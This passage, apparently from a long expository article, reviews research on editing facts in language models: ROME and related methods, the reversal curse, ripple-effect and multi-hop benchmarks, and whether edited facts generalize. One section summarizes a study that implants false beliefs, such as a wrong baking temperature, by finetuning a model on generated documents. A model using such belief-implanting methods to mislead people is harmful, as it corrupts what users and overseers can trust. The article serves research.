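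ROME's edits also carried over to most rewordings, which would be surprising if each wording had its own copy of the fact in a different place. Newer models provide similar evidence. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, about facts from Wikipedia, using questions that either followed the source's wording closely or were phrased more naturally. They found no significant difference in performance in 104 statistical tests. If models stored a separate copy for each wording, we would expect them to do better with the original wording, unless the training text contained the fact in many forms.

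### Edits that miss a synonym

A rewording can also replace the subject or the object with a synonym. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache. The edited model did so for "toothache", but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia".

ROME writes its edit under the key for "toothache". The phrase "tooth pain" ends in a different word and may produce a quite different key, so the edit may have little effect on it. The old association may still have covered both phrases, because a new entry under one key can leave an older, broader entry intact. Yona and colleagues found the same entity cell for most misspellings of a name, so different names for a subject can at least share a neuron.

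In their larger test, Niu and colleagues edited a person's field of work and asked the model for the matching occupation. If an edit changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, for example, the model should call him a linguist. The success rate on the edited statements was 99.8 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 100 per cent in LLaMA-2 7B, but on the occupations it was 52.4 and 58.4 per cent. This test is harder than replacing the subject with a synonym, because ROME sets its new value to produce the word "linguistics", and the model has to use that value to produce "linguist".

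### Contexts that bring back the old answer

An edit can also fail when the question is unchanged but other text comes before it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They edited models to say, for example, that Tim Cook works for the BBC, then added one of three kinds of text before the prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of Apple, the word "Apple" repeated many times, or a question that mentioned the old fact.

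In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one on every edited prompt and on at least 94.9 per cent of rewordings. With the added text, the model gave the old answer in 55.0 per cent of cases after a summary, 61.7 per cent after repetition and 38.4 per cent after a question. With AlphaEdit, a newer method, the model gave the old answer more often after a summary, in 72.5 per cent of cases.

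These rates don't show how often edits fail in general, because to build the test, the researchers edited models with three methods and kept only the prompts that brought back the old answer. The added text is also about the old answer and usually names it. A model that reads "Apple" ten times may say "Apple" by copying, whether or not any weights still link Tim Cook to the company. Repeating the name of a company he never worked for would help separate the two explanations.

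Xie and colleagues traced the return of the old answer mainly to attention heads in later layers. When they zeroed the most prominent heads in the model edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7 per cent. They also split each head's output matrix into directions. For some heads, a tenth of these directions were enough to put the old answer among the top five tokens in more than 70 per cent of cases. They infer that the heads contain the original knowledge, but a head that copied "Apple" from the added text would produce the same results.

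Their experiment on unlearning is less open to this objection. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to stop giving information about particular topics, then optimized strings of text to make it answer again. Zeroing selected directions in the late heads lowered the probability of the recovered answer from 54.0 to 29.0 per cent. These strings were not written as descriptions of the answer, so simple copying is less likely. However, optimization can push a model towards text it never learned as a fact, and the test had only 50 examples. Trying to recover false answers in the same way would be a useful control.

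### Why a key does not work backwards

Reversing a relation swaps the given entity and the answer. The correct completion of "The capital of Canada is" is Ottawa, and that of "Ottawa is the capital of" is Canada. A person who can complete one can usually complete the other, but the matrix W shows why a network might not be able to.

W turns the key for the Space Needle, k₁ = (0.6, 0.8), into the value for Seattle, v₁ = (1, 1). Suppose we feed Seattle back in:

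Wv₁ = (1.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1, −0.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 1) = (1.6, 1.2)

This vector points in a different direction from k₁. Getting from v₁ back to k₁ would take an anticlockwise turn, but applying W again moves the vector further clockwise because W turns every vector clockwise by about 8 degrees.

The transpose of W, which swaps its rows and columns, would work:

Wᵀv₁ = k₁(v₁ · v₁) + k₂(v₂ · v₁) = 2k₁ + 0 = (1.2, 1.6)

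This is twice k₁, so it identifies the Space Needle. W therefore contains enough information to recover the tower from the city. But when a model processes a prompt, it multiplies by W and never by W's transpose. The software does use the transpose during training, to calculate gradients. In a real MLP layer, the second matrix usually cannot be applied to its own output, because it takes in more numbers than it produces.

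To answer in reverse, the network would need either another entry, with the city as the key and the tower as the value, or some way to search its forward entries. Experiments are needed to find out which it has, because W is only one matrix and the rest of the network could supply what W lacks.

The Space Needle is a poor subject for an actual test, because Seattle has many landmarks. A model that completes "A landmark in Seattle is" with "Pike Place Market" has answered correctly, so its answer doesn't show a failure to reverse the fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states more precisely that a fact relating A to B has a fair reverse question only if the task specifies a valid inverse relation from B to A, and that exchanging the two names is not enough. Even with the right inverse, several answers may be correct. For example,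 a person has only one birthplace, but many people are born in the same city. In ParaRel, Niu and colleagues found only two one-to-one relations, both concerning capitals.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues made this failure widely known in 2023 with *The Reversal Curse*. In one test, they asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces the best-known example, in which GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but, when asked for her son's name, replied that it did not have that information. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the questions about a celebrity's parent but only 33 per cent of the reverse questions.

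These figures alone can't show that GPT-4 learned a fact in one direction and failed to reverse it. Most text that mentions both people is probably about Tom Cruise, so the model may have been trained far less often to predict his name from his mother's.

Berglund and colleagues' other test controlled for this. They invented celebrities and finetuned models on sentences that gave the name first and a description second, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". They then gave the models the description and asked for the name. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) points out that a model can deduce the answer only by inverting the training sentence. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) finetuned Gemma-3 4B on this dataset in the ordinary way, and it answered almost none of the reverse questions.

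### Causes and remedies

Recent experiments make it unlikely that models fail on reversed questions because they haven't learned that "is the parent of" and "is the child of" are inverses. In one of their tests, Coda-Forno and colleagues used 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its inverse. The training data gave 19,800 facts in both directions and 200 in the forward direction only. Despite the many examples of inversion, a model trained to predict the next token got almost none of the 200 right in reverse. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a separate set of controlled experiments, and attributes the failure to the left-to-right order of training. Its models answered forward and reverse questions about equally well when they were trained on facts in both orders.

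Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for the part of training that makes reversal possible. They compared two remedies. One was a BERT-style model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The other was a next-token model that first saw a sentence with a word blanked out, and then had to predict the complete sentence. In both cases, the model sometimes had to predict the first name in a fact from the second. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers never blanked out the first name:

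| Reverse questions | Fills in blanks | Next-token model with blanked copies | First name never blanked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Both remedies worked by training the models to also predict the name that came first, much as one would have to write a new entry into W with Seattle as the key. So neither taught the models to reverse facts they had learned in only one direction.

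The researchers also asked whether a successful model has one record of a fact or two. They found that the MLP neurons' activations just before the model answered were far apart for the forward and reverse directions of the same fact. They also tested whether a probe could tell if a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. For the next-token model, the probe did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as a sign that the two directions are stored as separate entries.

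This part of the evidence is weaker than the training results. A model's activations just before it answers "Ottawa" have to favour a different word than those just before it answers "Canada", so they would differ even if both answers came from one store. The two measurements also give conflicting results about how the models organize facts. The next-token model groups facts about the same subject more strongly when measured by distance, but the fill-in-the-blank model does when measured by the probe. The researchers acknowledge that the probe could have missed a nonlinear link between the two directions.

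Another remedy under study is to change the training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for a model with 1 billion parameters in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. The model then succeeded on 50 per cent of reversal tasks, compared with almost none when it trained on forward facts alone. They also proved that a single-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from such data. If so, a left-to-right model can reverse relations in principle, and the one-way matrix explains only why it doesn't do so automatically.

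### Reverse questions in recent models

Calderon and colleagues compared direct and reverse questions in their 13 models. To separate missing facts from facts that are hard to retrieve, they considered only facts that a model could reproduce when it saw the Wikipedia passage leading up to them. They also removed questions with more than one correct answer.

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 had to answer at once, it recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse questions. When it could write out intermediate reasoning first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. The newest models in the study were Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, so the results can't show whether later models still have the problem.

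These gaps are far smaller than GPT-4's, but the newer models may not have learned to reverse facts. Their training data may also contain the facts from Wikipedia in the opposite order. To find out whether the models can reverse facts, researchers would have to finetune them on invented facts stated in only one order, as Berglund and colleagues did.

The disadvantage disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one of them.

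A simpler explanation needs only forward entries. Suppose the question is which landmark is in Seattle, and the options are the Space Needle and the Colosseum. The prompt contains both names, so the network can look up each one. W turns k₁ into v₁, which matches Seattle, and k₂ into v₂, which does not. The network can choose the right option without going from Seattle to the Space Needle. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, because a model can name some candidates and then check each in the forward direction. A model whose store works in only one direction could therefore succeed on these tests.

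### Reversing an edited fact

Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits hold in reverse, using the two relations about capitals. After ROME had changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but in reverse its output still matched Ottawa with Canada and Rome with Italy. The edits succeeded in at least 96 per cent of cases in the original direction. In reverse, they succeeded in 23.7 and 25.2 per cent of cases for the two relations in GPT-2 XL, and in 33.4 and 33.6 per cent in LLaMA-2 7B.

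This failure may have a different cause from the reversal curse, which it resembles. An invented celebrity has no earlier description, so a model that fails to produce the name has not learned to go from the description to the name. An edited model may have learned both directions during training. ROME then writes a new value under the key for Canada and leaves the entries for Ottawa and Rome unchanged. The failure shows how little the edit changed, and is weak evidence about whether the model originally had one entry for the fact or two.

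The edit also creates a conflict that does not arise with the invented celebrities. If Rome is the capital of Canada and each city can be the capital of only one country, Rome can no longer be the capital of Italy. To complete "Rome is the capital of" correctly, the model must therefore drop a second true fact, which the edit did not target. The model might have failed this test even if it could reverse new facts perfectly.

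A better test would start with a fact that a model can already complete in both directions, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Researchers could remove the parts needed to complete "The capital of Canada is" and then prompt the model for the country whose capital is Ottawa. If the model still produced "Canada", it could complete the reverse without those parts. If it failed, both directions would depend on some of those parts, which might store the fact or only give access to it.

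## Consequences that take more than one step

A reversed question is still about the same fact, but most consequences of an edit are other facts. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". If the tower really stood there, some other answers about it would have to change too:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
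| Which country is the Space Needle in? | United States | France |
| What language do most people near it speak? | English | French |
| What currency do its visitors pay in? | US dollars | Euros |
| Which firm designed it? | John Graham & Company | No change |
| How tall is it? | 184 metres | No change |

Seattle built the tower for its 1962 World's Fair, and the edit doesn't determine whether Paris held that fair or someone moved the tower later. A test should therefore use only consequences that follow from the edit together with facts the edit leaves unchanged, such as Paris being in France.

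### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, defined the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model would have to add, change or drop to be consistent with it. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has four tests of what should change and two of what should not:

| Test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
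| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule about the relation | The Space Needle is in France, because Paris is |
| Compositionality I | The edited fact combined with a fact about the new object | The mayor of the Space Needle's city is the mayor of Paris |
| Compositionality II | A fact about another subject combined with the edited fact | The tower that housed the restaurant SkyCity is in Paris |
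| Subject aliasing | The edited fact under another name for the subject | An edit to Prince's siblings also holds for his full name |
| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the same subject | The Space Needle is still 184 metres tall |
| Preservation | Other objects of a relation that can have several | Prince keeps his sister Tyka after gaining an invented brother |

The benchmark contains 4,000 edits to facts from Wikidata. Half are facts that had only recently entered the database, so an older model would not have learned them. The rest are false, and half of those concern subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. To make a false edit, the researchers replaced a fact's object with another of the same type, such as Paris with London as the capital of France. For each of the 54 relations they covered, they listed by hand the relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working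 out the new answers. If someone's mother changes, for example, their siblings, aunts and uncles may change too. Software then applied the rules and turned the results into about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only follow-up questions that the model could answer before the edit. A low score therefore can't mean that the model never knew who the mayor of Paris was. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, as percentages averaged over the three sets of edits. MEND, the one new method here, trains a second network to turn ordinary finetuning updates into more local ones:

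| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

The results in the last column may be the most damaging. After a ROME edit, the model lost on average more than 60 per cent of the unrelated facts about the same subject that it had given correctly before. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts would miss this damage because they are about other subjects. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, for example, the model could still correctly place Pike Place Market in Seattle but get the Space Needle's height wrong.

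The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 per cent over all six tests, depending on the model. Aliases were the easiest test, with scores of 86.8 per cent or higher throughout. A comparison method left the weights unchanged and put the edit in the prompt, asking the model to imagine that it was true. In LLaMA-7B, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. With this method, GPT-3 still scored only 31 to 69 per cent on logical generalization, partly because it often declined to answer.

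Scores from this benchmark are hard to compare between models because each model's score covers only the edits that worked in that model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* ran 100 of the edits on newer models, and between 18 and 99 worked, depending on the model and method. The paper therefore warns against reading much into differences between the models' scores.

### MQuAKE

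*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. A two-hop question combines two facts, linked by an entity called the bridge. In "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", the bridge is the Prime Minister. If an edit changes the Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer has to change too, although the edit contains nothing about anybody's spouse.

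MQuAKE's questions have two to four hops and depend on up to four edits. One asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before editing, the answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the correct answer becomes Beijing. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and MQuAKE counts a model as correct if it answers any of them correctly. The dataset includes only chains in which GPT-J knew every unedited fact.

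These are the results for GPT-J, in per cent, on a set of 3,000 questions that the researchers corrected in 2024:

| Method | Edited facts recalled | All facts in the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Finetuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
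| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

ROME scored 7.4 per cent on the multi-hop questions. If GPT-J combined edited facts as well as it combines its own, the score should have been about 34 per cent, which is 40.5 per cent of 84.6. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods were "hard coding" new facts instead of integrating them.

The last column suggests a second problem. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "James Watt" and then answer an ordinary question about him, so it shouldn't need to combine facts internally. ROME still reached only half the unedited score. Some edits may have stopped working in the longer prompt, or they may have damaged other facts the model needed, as they did in RippleEdits.

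The gap was even wider on 1,868 questions about real changes between 2021 and 2023. GPT-J reproduced every fact edited with ROME but correctly answered only 0.3 per cent of the multi-hop questions, down from 34.3 per cent before editing.

Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping the edits in a searchable list outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, has the unedited model split the question into parts, answer each part, and check its answer against the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J got 38.9 per cent of the 3,000 questions right, nearly the same share as before editing. This shows that GPT-J can work with the new facts when it reads them as text.

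### Results for current models

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports that in newer models the outcome depends heavily on where the edited fact comes in the chain. If it comes last, as in the question about SkyCity's tower, the answer is "Paris", the word the edit trained the model to produce. If it comes first, as in the question about the mayor of the Space Needle's city, the answer is a fact about Paris that the model had already learned and the edit did not include.

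Shi finetuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on each new fact and six paraphrases of it. The training could change every attention and MLP layer, so the edits were not confined to one place. The models recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts. They correctly answered 81 to 89 per cent of two-hop questions whose answer was the new object. When the edited fact was the first step towards a different answer, they were right only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 54 per cent on the same chains before the edit.

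In Qwen2.5's main test set, 241 of the 300 questions ended in the new object. A method can therefore get a respectable average while failing most of the other 59, which are harder. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* makes the same distinction for ROME, which also matters for interpreting the older averages.

### The second lookup may come too late

One explanation for these failures is that a transformer passes through its layers only once. Take a small network that stores the countries of cities in layer 1 and the cities of landmarks in layer 2. Asked for Seattle's country, it answers from layer 1. Asked for the country of the Space Needle's city, it finds Seattle in layer 2, after the layer that could have turned Seattle into the United States. The two-hop question works only if a later layer holds another copy of the countries:

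| Question | Countries in layer 1 only | Countries in layers 1 and 3 | Both copies, with layer 1 edited to put Seattle in Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of Seattle | United States | United States | Canada |
| Country of the Space Needle's city | No answer | United States | United States |

(In the last column, the network reads its answer to the direct question from layer 1.)

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this order of events in six unedited models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge and Yoko Ono as the answer. They copied the vector at "Imagine" from a given layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe the entity the vector represents. If the description named John Lennon, the model had found the bridge by that layer.

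On questions the models answered correctly, this method found the bridge at the end of the first hop in 46 to 75 per cent of cases and the final answer at the last token in 71 to 86 per cent. The bridge usually appeared at an earlier layer than the answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge appeared at about layer 8 on average and the answer at about layer 17.

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge should appear later when the model gets the question wrong. In LLaMA 3 8B it did, at about layer 12 instead of layer 9. But the difference was tiny in LLaMA 2 7B, and in two of the other models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases.

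Biran and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from an intervention they call back-patching. They took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue, which left more layers to process the bridge. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32 to 66 per cent of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position.

A question counts as repaired in those percentages if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, and patching in vectors from unrelated prompts would show how many. But luck doesn't easily explain why the successes were concentrated in particular layers, or why putting the vector back into a high layer never helped at the end of the first hop.

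The explanation accounts better for the failures of unedited models than for the extra failures after an edit, because ROME usually writes into layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, which should make the new city available early. But it might explain failures in which the edited fact comes second. Biran and colleagues infer that the middle and upper layers hold the information for the second hop, so an edit to an early layer could change the direct answer without changing a copy of the fact in a later layer. Hochman and colleagues' alternative paths ended much deeper in the network than the original ones, which would be consistent with this.

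*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve earlier hops in earlier layers and later hops in later ones, and looks for other mechanisms where they do not.

### The consequence may have its own entry

A model can learn that the Space Needle is in the United States without inferring it from the city, because plenty of text states the country directly. Training could therefore have produced separate entries for the tower's city and its country. If so, editing the city would leave the country unchanged. The same can happen with longer chains, so a model may link WALL-E to Emeryville because articles about Pixar mention both, without going through its director, Andrew Stanton.

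On this account, a wrong answer after an edit should usually be the old one. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and method. With ROME, the old answer came back in 27 per cent of the failures in GPT-2 XL, 24 per cent in GPT-NeoX and 20.5 per cent in LLaMA. In the rest, the model gave some other wrong answer or wrote something like "unknown". Separate entries could explain why the old answers came back, but a surviving entry for the United States doesn't explain why a model would say the tower's country is unknown. The edit could have blocked access to the separate entry, as it seems to have done with unrelated facts.

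When ROME edited GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Text about a famous person or place is more likely to state the consequences outright, so the model would have more separate entries that need updating. Cohen and colleagues suggest a related reason, that edits to popular subjects affect more facts.

A calculation with gradients could test for shared weights. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on the edited fact and g₂ the gradient of the loss on its consequence. A small training step of size η on the edited fact changes the loss on the consequence by approximately

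−η (g₁ · g₂)

If the gradients for the two facts point in similar directions, learning that the tower is in Paris also makes "France" more likely. If the facts depend on different weights, the dot product of the gradients is zero and the probability of "France" doesn't change. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) uses the similarity of the gradients to indicate whether an edit will carry over to related facts. Low similarity would not prove that the facts are stored separately, since two facts can use the same weights in unrelated ways.

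Researchers can also choose questions whose answers a model is unlikely to have memorized. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded every question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model answered correctly without the first entity or the first relation. For example, they dropped a question if the model completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

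### The edit may supply only a word

An edit that trains a model to say "Paris" can succeed without making the rest of the network treat the tower's city as Paris. Suppose the vector at the end of "the city of the Space Needle" has two numbers. The output layer uses the first to choose a name, Seattle if it is positive and Paris if it is negative. A later matrix uses the second to look up the country, the United States if it is positive and France if it is negative:

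| | Vector | City named | Country found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 1) | Seattle | United States |
| Edit that changes only the word | (−1, 1) | Paris | United States |
| Edit that changes the city | (−1, −1) | Paris | France |

Both edits would score perfectly on the direct question. Niu and colleagues had already found some evidence of this when they showed that ROME could make a model say "linguistics" without making it say "linguist", but Shi looked at the vectors themselves.

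In one of Shi's examples, the edit gives a person Japanese citizenship, and the question asks for the head of state of the country she is a citizen of. Shi compared the vector at the end of the phrase for her country with the vector that the unedited model has for Japan in a plain sentence, "This is about Japan". If h is the first vector and e the second, the distance is

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the median distance from the vector to the new answer over such questions rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after finetuning, even though the models had learned to give the new answer. The share of questions in which the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose from 23 per cent to only 38 per cent.

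Shi then replaced only the vector at that position with the unedited model's vector for the new entity. On fill-in versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21 to 28 per cent, depending on how Shi had trained the model, to 54 or 55 per cent. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. So the edited models could still perform the second hop if they had the right entity. The models' errors are consistent with this, since 25 to 56 per cent of them repeated the bridge, such as answering "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

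If this diagnosis is right, training the vector should help more than training on examples of reasoning. Shi tested it with a method called LEGIBLE, which adds a term to the training loss that pulls the vector for "the country of citizenship of" this person towards the model's own vector for Japan. A further term keeps other people's countries where they were. CaKE, an existing method, instead trains on practice questions that use the new fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the edited fact came first:

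| Model | Original facts, before editing | Finetuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54 | 30 | 27 | 71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51 | 30 | 34 | 62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 30 | 31 | 63 |

LEGIBLE's training included no two-hop questions, so the improvement is good evidence that the vector matters. When Shi put the old entity back into models trained to match the new one, accuracy on the fill-in questions fell from 51–53 per cent to 12–31 per cent.

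The late-lookup account predicts some of this too, because replacing the vector in an early or middle layer also gives the model the bridge sooner. But if the new country had simply appeared late, the vector should have moved toward that country's reference vector by layer 24, and after ordinary finetuning it had not. The model could still represent the new country in some other form, which the distance from one reference vector would miss.

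Shi's study is a single-author preprint, and its main evidence concerns finetuning, whereas ROME writes directly into the subject's vector. AlphaEdit, which edits the early MLP layers at the subject, was the only existing method that moved the vector towards the new entity. Shi reports that the edited model answered two-hop questions to the extent that the vector moved. An edit confined to a few layers can therefore do more than make the model produce a new word.

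### How often unedited models combine their own facts

An edited model that fails a two-hop question might also have failed it before the edit. Researchers therefore need to measure how often the unedited model can combine facts that it certainly has. They need to do this without letting the model write out its reasoning, because once it has written the intermediate answer, it can treat the two hops as separate, easier questions.

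In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured this in recent open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. They built 200 chains of each length from 30 Wikidata relations that have a single answer, as in "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They tested each model only on chains in which it knew every fact. They also dropped chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that are not neighbours in the chain, which rules out some memorized shortcuts.

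For comparison, they wrote the facts into the prompt with invented names, so that the model's memory was no help, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. The table shows how often the models gave the right answer without written reasoning:

| Number of hops | Facts from memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 to 64% | 100% |
| 3 | – | At least 94% |
| 4 or more | At most 12% | Falls steeply, to 29% or less at six hops |

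The models could recall each fact and could combine two facts perfectly when both were in the prompt, but they often couldn't combine two facts from memory. This agrees with the 40.5 per cent that Zhong and colleagues found for GPT-J and the 51 to 54 per cent that Shi found for newer models, although the questions differ. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models retrieved the right bridge but their higher layers often didn't use it.

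Models don't automatically combine facts in the prompt either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens, then tested them. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The three released models in *ImplicitHop* had probably had much more training, but they also had limits. When the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, they could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but they named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time.

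So a large part of the failure on MQuAKE is unrelated to editing. An edited model that gets half of its two-hop questions right may be using the new fact as well as it uses any other. But this doesn't explain all of the failure. After Shi finetuned a new fact into the first hop, the Qwen models correctly completed only 37 per cent of the chains that each had completed correctly with its original facts.

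Memorized shortcuts are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the original and new chains. The original chain may have benefited from one, such as a person's name appearing beside that of her head of state, and the new chain never had one, which would make the comparison unfair to the edit. But in Shi's other results, models trained with LEGIBLE did better on the new chains than they had on the originals, so the new chains can't have been much harder in themselves.

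### Facts taught by many documents

An edit gives a model one or a few sentences about a new fact, whereas a model learns most of its facts from varied text that mentions them in many contexts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods by putting 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F.

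For document training, another language model first described a world in which the fact was true, then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers set in that world. The researchers finetuned the model being tested on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For the weight edits, they used AlphaEdit on each claim in the description. They also tried stating the fact in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts.

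The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without stating it. For the cake example, they asked for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

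Facts taught through document training or prompting carried over to these tasks, except for blatantly false ones such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Facts edited in with AlphaEdit mostly didn't carry over, and the edit often established one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others. Training on paraphrases of the description carried over less well than training on varied documents, so the variety seems to matter.

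Most models trained on the documents also kept the false fact when another model argued against it over four turns, while models that had only read it in the prompt often gave it up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried a compromise, training a model on documents about many facts so that it would accept new ones from its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the new facts held up less well to challenges than a single fact taught through 10,000 documents.

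The descriptions behind the documents included some of each fact's implications, so these results do not establish that facts learned from text have the consequences that edited facts lack. If a document on the invented world discussed how quickly bakery ovens wear out at 450°F, the model could repeat that when estimating the maintenance budget instead of inferring it. Slocum and colleagues included the implications partly to settle the kind of question that the relocated Space Needle leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of a year. To measure inference, someone would have to remove a chosen set of consequences from every document and then ask the model about exactly those.

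The comparison also changes several things at once. Document training used tens of thousands of texts and could adjust weights throughout the model, while AlphaEdit received a list of short claims rewritten to fit its format. AlphaEdit is a method for replacing the object of a fact with another, so it is poorly suited to a story about baking that has many parts. The tasks also let the model write at length, so it could state the temperature first and then reason from it.

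Training a model on text does not guarantee that it can combine the facts it learns when it has to answer immediately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers finetuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which rules out memorized answers. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. After most edits, a model also has to combine a new fact with older ones. Shi's finetuned models did this about 30 per cent of the time.

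## Whether storing a fact requires that it generalize

After an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, a model may give the new location under many wordings of the question but still answer that visitors pay in dollars. Perhaps the model stores the new fact but fails to draw its consequences, or perhaps it stores something less than the fact, such as a tendency to produce "Paris" after certain words. Which description is right depends on how widely a model must apply a fact to count as storing it, and researchers who disagree about where facts are stored often make different assumptions about this.

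### Thin, thick and intermediate views

On the thin view, a location stores a fact if it holds what the model needs to answer at least one prompt that asks for the fact. On the thick view, a location stores the fact only if what it holds supports all or most uses of the fact, including answering reversed questions and deriving multi-step consequences. An intermediate view requires what the location holds to work for reworded prompts but not for inferences, because other parts of the network do the inference.

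Few researchers state their view in these terms, but their descriptions of results often imply one. An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, comes close to the thin view. The researchers trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people until it predicted the first token of each fact with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then finetuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was practically zero, even in a version with about 7,000 parameters per person, trained on each person 1,350 times. The paper still describes the facts as memorized, but in a disorganized form that prevents the model from extracting them.

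Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, also write that facts can be "stored but remain inaccessible", and their mathematical model supports this description. Finetuning the model on questions about some facts can make the question format activate features from its earlier training, so that the model can also answer questions about facts the finetuning never mentioned. Training on other facts can't have supplied those answers, so the weights must have held them before the model could answer the questions. The theory covers only a one-layer network, but this reasoning would apply to a larger one too.

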